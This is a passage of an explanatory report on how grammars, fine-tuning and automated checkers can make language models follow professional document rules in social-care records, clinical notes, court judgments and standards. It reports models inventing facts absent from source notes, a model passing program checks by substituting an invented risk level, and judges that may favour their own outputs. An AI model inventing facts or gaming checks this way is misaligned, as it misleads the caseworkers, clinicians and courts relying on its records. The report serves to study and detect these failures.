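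Drafting first also helps with prose. When Lee and colleagues had models write freely and then convert the text to LaTeX, the loss in writing quality shrank to between 0.5 and 7.0 points. Turning on the models' built-in thinking did not close the gap, although it helped a lot with math and science. Reddy and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries limited to 256 tokens, and a model judge preferred the draft-first version about 80% of the time for both faithfulness and overall quality.

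For the visit record, the free draft could cover what Ruth Lane saw, heard and thought, and a second pass would sort it into the five sections. This roughly doubles the text the model has to generate. It also creates another chance to change "I don't want anybody else coming in" into something smoother, so the second pass should receive the original notes as well as the draft.

Another option is to train the model on the grammar beforehand. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that this yields an average gain of 9.8 points and requires no extra computation when the model generates text.

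### The eight rules, one by one

The council's rules range from simple for a grammar to impossible, and a guarantee covers only the form, never the content:

| Rule | What a grammar can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Five headings in order | Guarantee it |
| 2. Dates as DD/MM/YYYY | Guarantee it in a date field, approximate it in prose |
| 3. Risk level from a closed list | Guarantee it |
| 4. At most 600 words | Guarantee it in principle, usually approximate it |
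| 5. No bullets or bold | Guarantee it for every marker the grammar bans, but not stop lists written without markers |
| 6. The person's own words, quoted and attributed | Approximate it, with a new grammar for each visit |
| 7. Observation apart from opinion | Nothing useful |
| 8. "No information recorded" in empty fields | Guarantee the wording and ban blanks |

Even the guarantees depend on how carefully someone writes the grammar. Ray's calendar schema requires a date to have four digits, then two, then two, so it would accept month 99. A better grammar for rule 2 would limit the month to 01 to 12 and the day to 01 to 31. It still couldn't distinguish 03/11/2026 from 11/03/2026, and it wouldn't prevent "last Tuesday" in a paragraph.

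A parser can count words to enforce the 600-word limit, but at that point the mask can only force the model to stop, perhaps mid-sentence and before the "Actions agreed" heading. A separate limit for each section would protect the later headings but could still cut a sentence short. JSON Schema's built-in length limit counts characters, so it can only approximate a word limit.

No fixed grammar can contain what Ada Okafor will say, so enforcing Rule 6 would take a new grammar for each visit. A program could copy the quotations from the visit's notes into a closed list and build a grammar that allows nothing else between quotation marks. XGrammar compiled Chavan's schemas fast enough to make this practical. The model could then choose a quotation but not reword it. It could still attribute the quotation to the wrong person, or paraphrase Okafor elsewhere without quotation marks.

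For rule 7, a grammar could require every sentence under "Assessment and risk level" to begin with "In Ruth Lane's opinion". That would label the opinions in that section, but "She looked unkempt" could still appear under "Observations". Banning words such as "seemed" would catch only a few opinions, because whether a sentence states an opinion depends on its meaning, and a grammar constrains only its characters.

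### Fixed headings with free text inside

Most professional documents mix fixed parts with ordinary prose, and a grammar can do the same. A simplified one for the visit record might look like this:

```
record: "Visit details\n" date ". " text
        "Observations\n" text
        "Views of the person\n" text
        "Assessment and risk level\n" text
        "Risk level: " level ".\n"
        "Actions agreed\n" text
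level:  "Low" | "Medium" | "High" | "No information recorded"
text:   one or more lines of prose, or "No information recorded.\n"
```

The vertical bars separate alternatives, and \n marks the end of a line. At a heading, the mask fixes the wording. Inside the prose, it allows almost everything, so α stays close to 1 and the mask barely changes the model's probabilities. The definition of "text" has to exclude lines that match a heading, or the parser could not detect where a section ends. Lee and colleagues solved this in their Markdown format by banning "##" at the start of any line of prose.

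A looser version lets the model write freely until it produces a particular tag, which turns the grammar on for the next few words. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that does this for models that call other software in the middle of a reply. In a visit record, "Risk level:" could be the tag for the closed list. This is a weak way to enforce a binding convention because the constraint never applies if the model doesn't write the tag, so the risk level could be missing. A grammar for the whole record prevents this omission.

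Custom grammars can also reduce accuracy in models trained mostly on JSON output. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on math with a JSON mask, but its accuracy fell by 59 points with an XML mask. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's structured-output training covered only JSON.

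It is probably safer to have the model fill in five JSON fields and let an ordinary program print the headings and the text. Dahl and Martínez divided the work the same way for legal citations. This design also suits hosted models that support constrained decoding only for JSON.

### Steering style through token scores

A mask is all or nothing. A gentler method nudges the model's scores toward a style, so that typical words become more likely without becoming compulsory. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tried this in January 2026 with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Ahmed counted which tokens follow one another in three collections: *Don Quixote*, news headlines and scientific abstracts. During generation, the program changed each token's score *z*, the number from which the model calculates its probability:

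new *z* = *z* + λ × (weighted sum of log *P*)

Here *P* is how often the token follows the preceding one or two tokens in the collection, or how common it is overall, and λ sets the strength of the nudge.

It worked in one case, *Don Quixote* with λ at 0.1, where a measure of distance from the target style improved by 24.7% and the text became more fluent by the model's own measure. For headlines and abstracts, no setting improved the style, and strong settings produced repetitive nonsense. Asking the model to write in the style of Cervantes improved the *Don Quixote* measure by 76.7%, and fine-tuning on headlines improved the headline measure by 93.3%.

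The experiment is weak evidence against the general idea because the formula seems to have the opposite of its intended effect. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so adding it lowers a token's score. Ahmed added it only for tokens found in the collection for that context, so the method as described penalizes the words of the target style. That would explain why the headline version used fewer headline words as λ rose. A corrected version might do better, though it would still have to outperform a one-sentence prompt.

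Banning individual words is more dependable. GPT-4.1 kept using em dashes after Freeburg's ban, and a mask that removed every token containing one would have stopped it. But a ban can also affect the content. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews as positive or negative, then blocked those two words and allowed only alternatives such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. An agency with a list of prohibited terms should therefore put the approved replacements in the prompt as well as in the mask, so that the model doesn't favor a word the mask blocks.

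## Fine-tuning on domain documents

A grammar can enforce the headings of a visit record but has almost no effect on the prose under them. Fine-tuning can change that prose by adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its probabilities) until the model is likely to write the way the agency does. The agency needs suitable documents and either a model whose weights it can download or a provider that offers fine-tuning.

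### Three methods and what each learns from

Supervised fine-tuning learns from example documents. The training program takes an input *x*, such as a social worker's notes, and the finished record *y*, and adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>)

The sum runs over the tokens of the record, so the loss is high when the model gives the real record a low probability. If the record contains the token "Medium" and the model gave it a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.8, it would add only 0.22.

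Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of drafts in which somebody, ideally a professional, has marked one as better. It reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*(*y*⁺) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*⁺)) − log(*p*(*y*⁻) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*⁻))])

*y*⁺ is the preferred draft, *y*⁻ is the rejected one, *p* is the model in training and *p*<sub>0</sub> is a frozen copy from before this stage. As in the formula for reward models, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, but DPO needs no separate reward model. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. At first *p* and *p*<sub>0</sub> are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred draft 20 times more probable than before and the rejected one five times less probable. The bracket is then log 100, or about 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.49.

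Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that learns from scores. The model writes several drafts from the same input, a rubric gives each draft a reward *r*, and the program compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

Four drafts with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 have advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first draft more probable and the last one less probable. If all four drafts get the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that case, even if every draft is bad.

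Many projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with these methods to save memory. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A 5,000-by-5,000 grid of weights contains 25 million numbers, but LoRA can build its addition by multiplying a 5,000-by-8 grid by an 8-by-5,000 grid, which together contain only 80,000.

### Why layout comes more easily than content

The heading "Views of the person" appears at the same point in every record, so training reinforces it thousands of times. What the person said differs each time, and the model has to find it in the notes. The supervised fine-tuning loss doesn't weight errors by how much they matter. A wrong risk level is one improbable token, and it may add no more to the loss than an unusual synonym.

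Old records also contain facts that were never in the notes. Suppose Ruth Lane knew from a phone call that a client's risk was Medium, and entered that level in the record without noting the call. The training example then pairs notes that give no level with a record that gives one. Over many such examples, the model can reduce the loss only by learning how often each level occurs and guessing accordingly. It therefore learns to break rule 8, which requires "No information recorded", even though the records it trains on look compliant.

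Preference pairs and rubrics can penalize an invented risk level only if whoever compares or scores the drafts checks them against the notes.

### Clinical notes

Doctors' notes vary a lot, which makes them awkward examples to imitate. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, found so much variation in a public collection of consultations that they did not use its notes for training. A panel of physicians first agreed on a "best practice" format, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro then wrote new notes in that format. The researchers trained Llama 2 13B in three main stages:

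1. The model imitated Gemini's notes for half of 1,358 dialogues, most of them synthetic.
2. For the other half, DPO treated Gemini's note as the preferred draft and the model's own as the rejected one.
3. For 147 dialogues, three physicians picked the best and worst of three drafts by the model, judging readiness for clinical use, correctness and adherence to the format. They also corrected small errors in the best draft.

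Imitation alone did surprisingly badly. Before any training, the chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.45 for the assessment and plan on a measure of words shared with Gemini's notes. A version that went straight to the first stage, imitation, scored 0.33, and the second stage raised this to 0.49. The paper describes the drafts after imitation as too wordy.

Three other physicians rated notes written by the finished model, LLaMA-Clinic, by Gemini and by human doctors for 40 dialogues, without knowing who wrote each note. In 90.4% of evaluations, they rated LLaMA-Clinic's notes acceptable or better for accuracy, completeness and readiness for real use. Gemini, which was only prompted, got the highest average on all three criteria. The ratings are weak evidence about format, because the researchers first standardized the spacing, capitals and style of all the notes to hide their source.

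In *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Mistral 7B to rewrite informal nursing notes from intensive care. The prompt gave six rules, such as spelling out non-medical abbreviations and keeping standard ones. They built 21,210 preference pairs from 8,838 original notes by ranking the sources of the drafts, rather than having clinicians compare the drafts in each pair. Rewrites by a GPT model that experts had checked ranked highest, followed by Mistral's own rewrites and then the nurses' originals. A model trained this way will probably pick up GPT's stylistic habits along with its better content.

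Clinical experts then scored 100 notes from each source on a 100-point scale. Training raised Mistral's accuracy from 65.2 to 79.6 and its completeness from 62.8 to 77.3. The rise in structural clarity, from 83.7 to 89.7, was not statistically significant. Content improved more than layout, probably because Mistral's layout was already decent and the prompt included the original note, with all the facts. Notes written by clinicians scored 98.0 for accuracy. Fan and colleagues did not test supervised fine-tuning, so the study cannot show whether DPO was necessary.

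Their own example of a note written by the trained model contains a serious fault. The nurse had recorded that the patient's oxygen concentration was down to 50%, without saying what it had been. The trained model wrote "from 60% to 50%", inventing the starting value, and did the same for two other ventilator settings. The untrained model invented no starting values in its version. A later reader might well prefer the trained model's version because it seems to describe the patient's progress more fully.

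*Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (Rodrigues and Lopes, December 2025) used a much larger training set, with 20,357 hospital admissions for training and 982 for testing. Nearly four days of training raised Mistral 7B's word overlap with the real summaries only from 21.55% to 22.29%, and Llama 2 7B got slightly worse. Rodrigues and Lopes describe the fine-tuned Mistral as competitive with commercial models. On this one measure, it was about level with GPT-4 given one example in the prompt (22.30%), but Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one example and no training, reached 30.90%.

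One clinician also rated the summaries of three admissions on a scale of 1 to 5. Fine-tuning raised Mistral's ratings from mostly 1s to mostly 2s, while GPT-4, given an example, got all 3s. The commercial models had an advantage because their prompts listed the headings. To save memory, the small models got a three-sentence prompt without headings, so they had to learn the structure from the training summaries. Rodrigues and Lopes did not measure how often their summaries followed it.

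### Court judgments

Two Chinese studies from 2026 measure style and legal content separately. Su, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to write a criminal judgment from a description of the facts. They had 2,004 judgments for training and 501 for testing. The model first imitated real judgments, with the relevant statutes in the prompt, and then went through GRPO with 16 drafts per case. The reward had three parts:

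- Legal correctness (60%) compared the statutes, charges, prison term and fine with those in the real judgment.
- Structure (30%) measured how closely the reasoning and the ruling resembled the real ones in meaning. A missing section scored zero.
- Reasoning quality (10%) rewarded a chain of thought of suitable length with little repetition.

The results for the 3-billion-parameter model, on scales from 0 to 1, support the view that imitation mostly teaches wording:

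| Measure | Prompt alone | Imitation | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the ruling | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Wording of the reasoning | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Statutes cited | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Charges | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Prison term | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Fine | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Imitation nearly doubled the score for the wording of the ruling but barely improved the prison terms. Su and colleagues argue more generally that imitation does not explicitly penalize faulty logic, so a model can write a judgment that sounds right but has no basis in law.

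The rubric's contribution is harder to isolate because the full system also had a much better search program for finding statutes, and the researchers do not report a version with only one of the two improvements. The reward also used much the same measures as the test, so some improvement on them was to be expected. No lawyer read the judgments. The scoring of criminal sentences is also generous. If the court imposed 36 months and the model wrote 24, the draft still earns two thirds of the marks for that item, although no court could issue it.

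*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scores style separately from content and reasoning. Without using any information about the case, a program compares a draft with 1,000 real judgments on five features: legal terms, subjective words, frequency of conjunctions, sentence length and shared stock phrases. For example, the real judgments average 64.7 Chinese characters per sentence, so a draft loses marks if its sentences are much shorter or longer. A model judge scores whether the draft covers the right people, facts, statutes and decision. The reasoning gets a third score, from a program if the steps are fixed in advance and otherwise from a model judge.

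The researchers trained Qwen3 8B in several ways. The style data had 4,000 training examples, the content data 2,736 and the reasoning data 9,550:

| Training | Style (out of 10) | Content (out of 100) | Reasoning (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
| Imitation | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| DPO | 5.21 | 58.13 | 54.47 |
| Imitation, then GRPO with a simple reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
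| Imitation, then GRPO with a trained reward model | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

Imitation more than doubled the style score but raised the content score by less than three points. GRPO with a reward model trained on the detailed scores improved content the most. The simple reward, which checked only the final answer for content, added almost nothing. DPO looks weak here, but GRPO had the advantage of starting from a model that had already imitated real judgments.

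The GRPO scores in the last row come from separate training runs, one for each kind of score, so Cai and colleagues do not show that one model can have all three improvements at once, or that training for style leaves content intact. When they merged their three reward models into one, it became worse at assessing style. The merged model picked the real judgment over a model's imitation 69.75% of the time, compared with 81.75% for the reward model trained only on style. Programs and model judges did all the scoring. The style score measures resemblance to the average judgment, so a draft could score well and still omit a compulsory heading. An agency that copies this method should write its binding conventions into the rubric as separate pass-or-fail items.

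### The clearest comparison with prompting

None of these clinical and legal studies isolates style and compares good prompting with fine-tuning. The best comparison comes from fiction and literary non-fiction. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programs, and three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors. The writers then judged pairs of passages, never their own, without knowing which came from a model.

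When the models had only a prompt with instructions and examples, the expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred the model's passage 62% of the time. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), which covers the same experiment in more detail, estimates that an expert judging only closeness to the author's style would pick the fine-tuned model's passage 74% of the time. The fine-tuned model's passages also had fewer clichés, and an AI-writing detector flagged 3% of them, compared with 97% of the prompted passages.

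Several of these findings probably apply to professional documents. Fine-tuning removed much of the default style that instructions and examples had left in place, in passages about as long as a visit record. It worked for nearly all of the 30 authors whose books the researchers used for training, and having more text by an author did not noticeably improve the results. Training and generation cost a median of $81 per author. College-educated readers without literary training preferred the models' writing for quality even when the models had only a prompt, so an agency should ask experienced practitioners whether a draft sounds right.

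Some features of this comparison do not carry over to professional documents. The judges chose the passage they liked better, and nobody had to check it against a set of notes. An author's books have one voice, while a council's old records come from hundreds of staff with different habits. No passage had to use compulsory headings or a closed vocabulary. The prompted models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at dropping their default style when asked. The 62% preference is encouraging for imitating a novelist, but it does not measure whether a draft meets a binding rule, such as a court's requirement for numbered paragraphs.

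### Training compared with a grammar

Ahn, Son and Yu (2026), in *STAGE*, compared training directly with constrained decoding. The model reads a report and a schema, and has to fill in the fields in JSON. To get correct answers cheaply, the researchers started from spreadsheets. A language model wrote a report around each table and proposed the JSON, and a program discarded any example with a value that it could not find in the table. This gave 18,560 examples for training and 851 for testing. These are the results for Qwen3 4B, in percent:

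| Method | Output fits the schema | Values correct | Whole output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.1 | 69.1 | 38.4 |
| Untrained, with a grammar | 95.2 | 66.9 | 34.3 |
| Trained | 98.2 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Trained, with a grammar | 94.1 | 88.5 | 74.5 |

The grammar improved the structure but made the values slightly worse, since blocking tokens cannot supply a fact the model has missed. Training improved both. Adding the grammar to the trained model seemed to make the results worse, but the scores are not quite comparable. The engine could not compile 53 of the 851 schemas, and these were excluded from the untrained model's score but not from the trained model's.

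The test data came from the same process as the training data, and every value could be copied from a table. On 194 real documents, such as tax forms and regulatory filings, training raised the share of outputs that fit the schema from 78.0% to 84.9% but lowered the share of correct values from 39.1% to 34.5%. At least for this model, the gain in structure carried over to unfamiliar documents but the gain in content did not.

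The choice of examples mattered even more than the choice of method. When Ahn and colleagues trained the same model on three other collections of JSON examples, it performed worse each time than it had without the training. The worst collection lowered the share of outputs that fit the schema by 47.9 percentage points.

A grammar is still the better tool for the visit record's five headings and list of risk levels, because even a 98.2% success rate means nearly two defective records in every hundred. Training is more useful for what a grammar cannot express, such as how to word an observation.

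### Faults copied from real records

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) provides the best evidence that models fine-tuned on human documents also learn their faults. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on summaries written by clinicians nearly doubled its unsupported statements, to 57, compared with prompting alone. Most of the errors were conditions, procedures and medications that the source did not mention. The fine-tuned summaries scored 3.03 for consistency but 4.53 for fluency and 4.43 for coherence, so a busy reader would have little reason to suspect the errors.

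In Rodrigues and Lopes's training data, the discharge summaries averaged 1,803 words, while the notes behind each one averaged 1,553 in total. They suspect that doctors add some details, such as follow-up instructions, when they write the summary, so the extra material is not necessarily made up. But a model trained on these pairs learns to add details that are not in the notes.

An agency can reduce the problem by removing from the training records every statement that the notes do not support. This is slow, but the number of records can be small. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) describes a suitable trial, which involves fine-tuning one copy of a model on 100 original summaries and another on 100 that annotators have cleaned, then counting the unsupported statements each copy writes. A council could look first for records that give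 a risk level when the notes do not.

### Conventions that change after training

A council can change its list of risk levels at short notice. If the rules are in a prompt or a grammar, someone can edit a line, but if they are in the model's weights, the council has to correct its training records, retrain the model and repeat its tests. None of the studies here measured how a fine-tuned model behaves when the convention it learned is replaced, so it is uncertain how much work an update would take.

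Epstein's test of Australian medical rules offers some indirect evidence. The models often stated superseded rules, though seeing the current clause usually corrected them. But those models had learned the rules from general training text, and a model that has seen the old list in thousands of near-identical records may be harder to correct. Repeating the training also takes a lot of staff time. The slowest step in building Wang and colleagues' LLaMA-Clinic was having physicians label drafts, and a new format would make many of those labels useless.

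It seems sensible to train only on conventions that rarely change, such as plain past-tense observations and accurate quotation, and to keep dates, thresholds and lists of permitted values in the prompt or the grammar. Before adopting a fine-tuned model, an agency could change one rule in the prompt, such as a heading's name, and count how often the model still follows the old rule.

### Losing the ability to follow other instructions

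Training on one kind of document can make a model worse at other tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happened to LLaMA-Clinic's chat model after further pretraining on hospital discharge summaries. The model took on the style of the summaries, followed instructions less well and made more things up. Its score for the assessment and plan fell from 0.45 to between 0.12 and 0.15, and only the later stages of training corrected these problems.

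Other studies have measured smaller losses. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on medical data lowered a model's average score on three general tests, including IFEval, from 86.1 to 81.3. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen3 4B's average IFEval answer shrank from 1,721 characters to 572. A model that has learned to answer briefly will fail to follow many instructions about length and required content, even if it still understands them.

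*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) is more reassuring, finding only low to moderate forgetting with current methods and slightly less in larger models. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. This one mainly tested whether models keep knowledge they already had. In *InstructReplay* (2026), fine-tuning three small models on new facts barely changed their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but their scores on tests that required written answers collapsed.

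A supplier could report an unchanged MMLU score to an agency buying a fine-tuned model, even if the model has largely stopped following written instructions. MMLU is one of the most common checks for forgetting. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), for example, used it before and after training a model on a manufacturer's technical documents.

There are several partial remedies. According to *Industrial-Instruction*, LoRA usually preserves more of a model's other abilities than full fine-tuning, but learns the target task less well. *RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used the original model to guide the new one during training, which recovered part of the loss on IFEval across five subject areas. *InstructReplay* describes the remedy that needs the fewest resources. Before training, the original model answers about ten thousand general instructions, and the developer mixes those answers in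 with the new material. This largely prevented the damage, and the models still learned nearly as much from the new material, although the study covered only short training runs on four-billion-parameter models.

Fine-tuning on a council's records may make a model worse at following unusual instructions. Suppose a manager adds a line to the prompt telling the model to leave a child's school out of one family's records. A model fine-tuned on thousands of records that name the child's school may include it anyway, even if it gets every heading right. The council should therefore test the model before and after training on one-off instructions like this, as well as on ordinary visit notes.

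## Checking and repairing drafts

Even a fine-tuned model with a good prompt and a grammar will break some rules, so an agency needs to find the breaches before a draft reaches a court or a case file. Most checking systems work in a loop:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A program checks every rule that code can decide.
3. A model judge checks the remaining rules, with the source notes in its prompt.
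4. The system sends the list of violations back to the model.
5. The model revises the draft, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for a limited number of rounds.
6. A person reads the result, along with any violations that remain.

The default version of Ada Okafor's visit record shows why the loop needs more than a program. The program would report the missing headings, the bullets and a risk level, "Low to moderate", that is not on the council's list. The model could then change the level to "Low" and pass every program check. Ruth Lane's notes give no risk level, so only a judge or a person who has the notes can catch the error.

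*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) argues that a draft should be checked by a different process from the one that produced it, because there are many defects that the process that created them cannot detect. In Kruthof's experiment, for example, the models' own closing checklists never flagged a departure.

The loop also needs a stopping rule. In *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), which describes a system for writing literature reviews, a program checks each paragraph up to six times and corrects simple formatting errors itself. A reviewer model then chooses the smallest repair that will work, from a direct edit to replanning the section, for at most three rounds. If problems remain, the system keeps the latest version, which is reasonable for a literature review but not for a court form, where a person should decide what happens next. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need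 Validation* (2026) proposes passing unresolved problems to a person. It also proposes a label for claims that the sources cannot settle, so that the model isn't pushed to invent support for them. Rule 8 of the visit record serves the same purpose.

### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of real violations that a checker finds. Precision is the share of its reports that are real violations.

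Suppose a draft policy manual contains 40 violations, and a checker reports 50, of which 32 are real. Its recall is 32/40, or 80%, and its precision is 32/50, or 64%. The checker misses eight violations. If the model acts on every report, it also makes 18 needless edits, each of which could damage a correct sentence. Running the same checker again may not help much, because it will probably miss the same eight.

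Low precision is hard to avoid when most of the text is compliant. In the earlier example of 100 visit records, 40 of the 800 checks failed. A judge with 80% recall would find 32 of those failures. If it also flagged 5% of the 760 passing checks, it would raise 38 false alarms, so more than half of its 70 reports would be wrong.

### A short program against seventeen models

A journal's instructions to authors are much like a court's formatting rules, and some apply only to certain kinds of article. In *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (September 2026), Ozaki tested how well open-weight models could enforce these instructions on a desktop computer, since journals often cannot send unpublished manuscripts to an outside service. The main test used an invented manuscript with 40 planted violations of a real journal's rules and six decoys, compliant passages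 that looked like violations. A corrected copy served as a control, for which the right answer was an empty list of violations.

Seventeen models took this test, and so did a 220-line program that used only pattern matching and arithmetic:

| Checker | Violations found | False alarms on the corrected copy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 31 of 40 | 0 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Best model (Qwen3.5 122B) | 36 of 40 | 1 | 12 minutes |
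| Both lists combined | 40 of 40 | 1 | 12 minutes |

The program found four violations that the best model missed:

- tables numbered in a different order from their first mention;
- a caption of 134 words where the limit was 100;
- a citation in round brackets instead of square ones;
- a database reference in the wrong format.

None of the 62 combinations of model and settings detected the table-numbering error. Ozaki judged that only four of the nine violations the program missed required somebody to interpret a statement. Better software could have caught the other five by reading the page layout or looking up a journal's official abbreviation.

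Ozaki therefore recommends checking drafts with the program first, then with lookups in outside databases, then with a model, and finally with a person. The order is sensible, but the test probably overstates how well the program works. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote the manuscript, planted the violations and wrote the program, all under Ozaki's direction. Real authors make mistakes that nobody anticipated when writing the code. The combined score also comes from adding two lists together, not from running the two checkers as one system.

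Another manuscript tested whether models would report breaches of rules that did not apply. It belonged to a category that was exempt from five rules and subject to eight others. Larger models did no better than smaller ones on this test or any of the others. An agency with separate rules for first visits and follow-ups would face the same problem, but could avoid much of it by having a program select the applicable rules and give only those to the judge.

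Giving the models a checklist of eight areas, instead of asking for every violation at once, helped nine of the 14 and made two worse. The other three found nothing either way.

### Reviewing national standards

China has more than 40,000 national standards in force. The standard GB/T 1.1 sets rules for drafting them, such as how to order sections, use defined terms, and word "shall", "should" and "may". *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) planted 7,306 errors of 25 types in 488 standards and asked 14 models to find them. A finding counted only if the model gave the correct section, error category and error type.

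With one prompt covering all the rules, these three models had the highest overall recall. The figures are percentages:

| Kind of error | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 75.8 | 71.9 | 65.1 |
| Content outside the stated scope | 76.0 | 81.8 | 70.9 |
| "Shall", "should" and "may" | 41.5 | 41.7 | 41.6 |
| Defined terms | 22.9 | 19.1 | 24.8 |
| References to other standards | 34.1 | 43.9 | 42.9 |
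| All errors | 52.0 | 50.5 | 49.9 |

Human reviewers, a mix of experts and trained graduate students, found 83.1% of the errors in a separate sample.

The check on words of obligation covered seven error types, including a duty written as a recommendation, a recommendation written as a duty, a vague phrase such as "as far as possible", and wording that contradicted the clause's content. The models missed or mislabeled most of these errors. Some types overlap. If a safety requirement says "should", a reviewer could reasonably report either a weakened duty or a contradiction with the content, but only one answer would count. The true detection rate is therefore probably somewhat higher than the measured 42%, but still too low to rely on for a policy in which "must" and "should" have different legal effects.

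Wang and colleagues then built a system of specialized reviewers. One model call reviews the whole standard, five others each cover one category, and several more each look for a single type of error. Programs also find possible errors. One extracts every sentence containing a word that expresses obligation, for a model to judge, and another compares the references in the text with the reference list. The system then merges the reports and removes duplicates.

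All 14 models found more errors this way, with recall rising by 12 to 28 points. GPT-5.5 did best, going from 50.5% to 73.1%. Without the general reviewer, recall fell to about 42%, lower than with the single prompt. The specialized system makes many more model calls, and the researchers did not compare it with running the single prompt several times and merging the results, so the benefit of specialization itself is uncertain.

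The extra recall seems to have come with much lower precision. The paper doesn't report precision, but its combined score includes a small penalty for reports that match no planted error. That score implies that the GPT-5.5 system made at least 145 unmatched reports per standard on average, alongside about 11 correct ones. The same calculation gives more than 50 for the human reviewers, so some unmatched reports probably identified real faults already in the standards, or found planted errors but labelled them wrongly. Even so, someone would have to read well over a hundred reports per standard to find the useful ones, and sending them all back to a model for automatic repair would be reckless.

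### How reliable is a model judge?

Model judges are good at confirming that a text satisfies a rule but much worse at noticing when it doesn't. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' verdicts with human labels on 653 constraints, each labeled satisfied, partly satisfied or broken. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 85.8%. But 555 of the constraints were satisfied, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 85.0% without finding a single violation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below 85.0%, though they did find some violations. The models were weakest on partly satisfied constraints, which they often marked as satisfied.

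The verdicts were also unstable. When Lee and colleagues ran the same check five times, GPT-5.2 with reasoning changed its verdict at least once on 14.7% of constraints, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 5.2%. Changing the layout of the judge's prompt also altered some verdicts.

Stronger judge models do better on difficult cases. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected criteria on which four judge models had disagreed. On the hardest of these, GPT-4o scored 56%, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and o3 85%, where guessing would score 50%. o3's score is probably too high, because o3 was one of the two models that set the official answers. Pan and colleagues also found that judging one criterion at a time, with an explanation, worked better than judging a whole checklist at once.

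The choice of judge matters especially for style. *LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow the Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms use. GPT-4o wrote factual statements in correct AP style, along with versions that broke its rules. Each model then received the flawed versions and had to write a news article that included every statement in its correct form. A judge scored the style and the coverage of the facts.

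Six different judges scored articles by the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, out of 100:

| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.7 |
| o3-mini | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.4 |

In the benchmark's main table, a score of 28.9 would put Llama fifth, and 10.4 would put it last. Other models' scores would also change under a new judge, but Xiao and colleagues do not show by how much. They describe the judging as fairly stable because the total score across all the benchmark's tasks changed little among the stronger judges, but that total hides the disagreement about AP style.

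Qwen2.5 72B scored highest on AP style in the main table, with 31.8, and was also the judge. DeepSeek-R1 came next with 30.6. Qwen may have written the best articles, or the judging may have favored its own work. Either way, a lead of about one point is too small to rank one model above the other when changing the judge can move a score by 18 points.

A claim that a model is "90% compliant" with a house style is hard to interpret unless the supplier names the judge model and reports how often it agreed with people on the same rules. The agency can measure this agreement itself by having staff label a few hundred checks, including plenty of real violations, and calculating the judge's precision and recall. It should repeat the test whenever the judge model changes.

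### Whether models can fix what a checker finds

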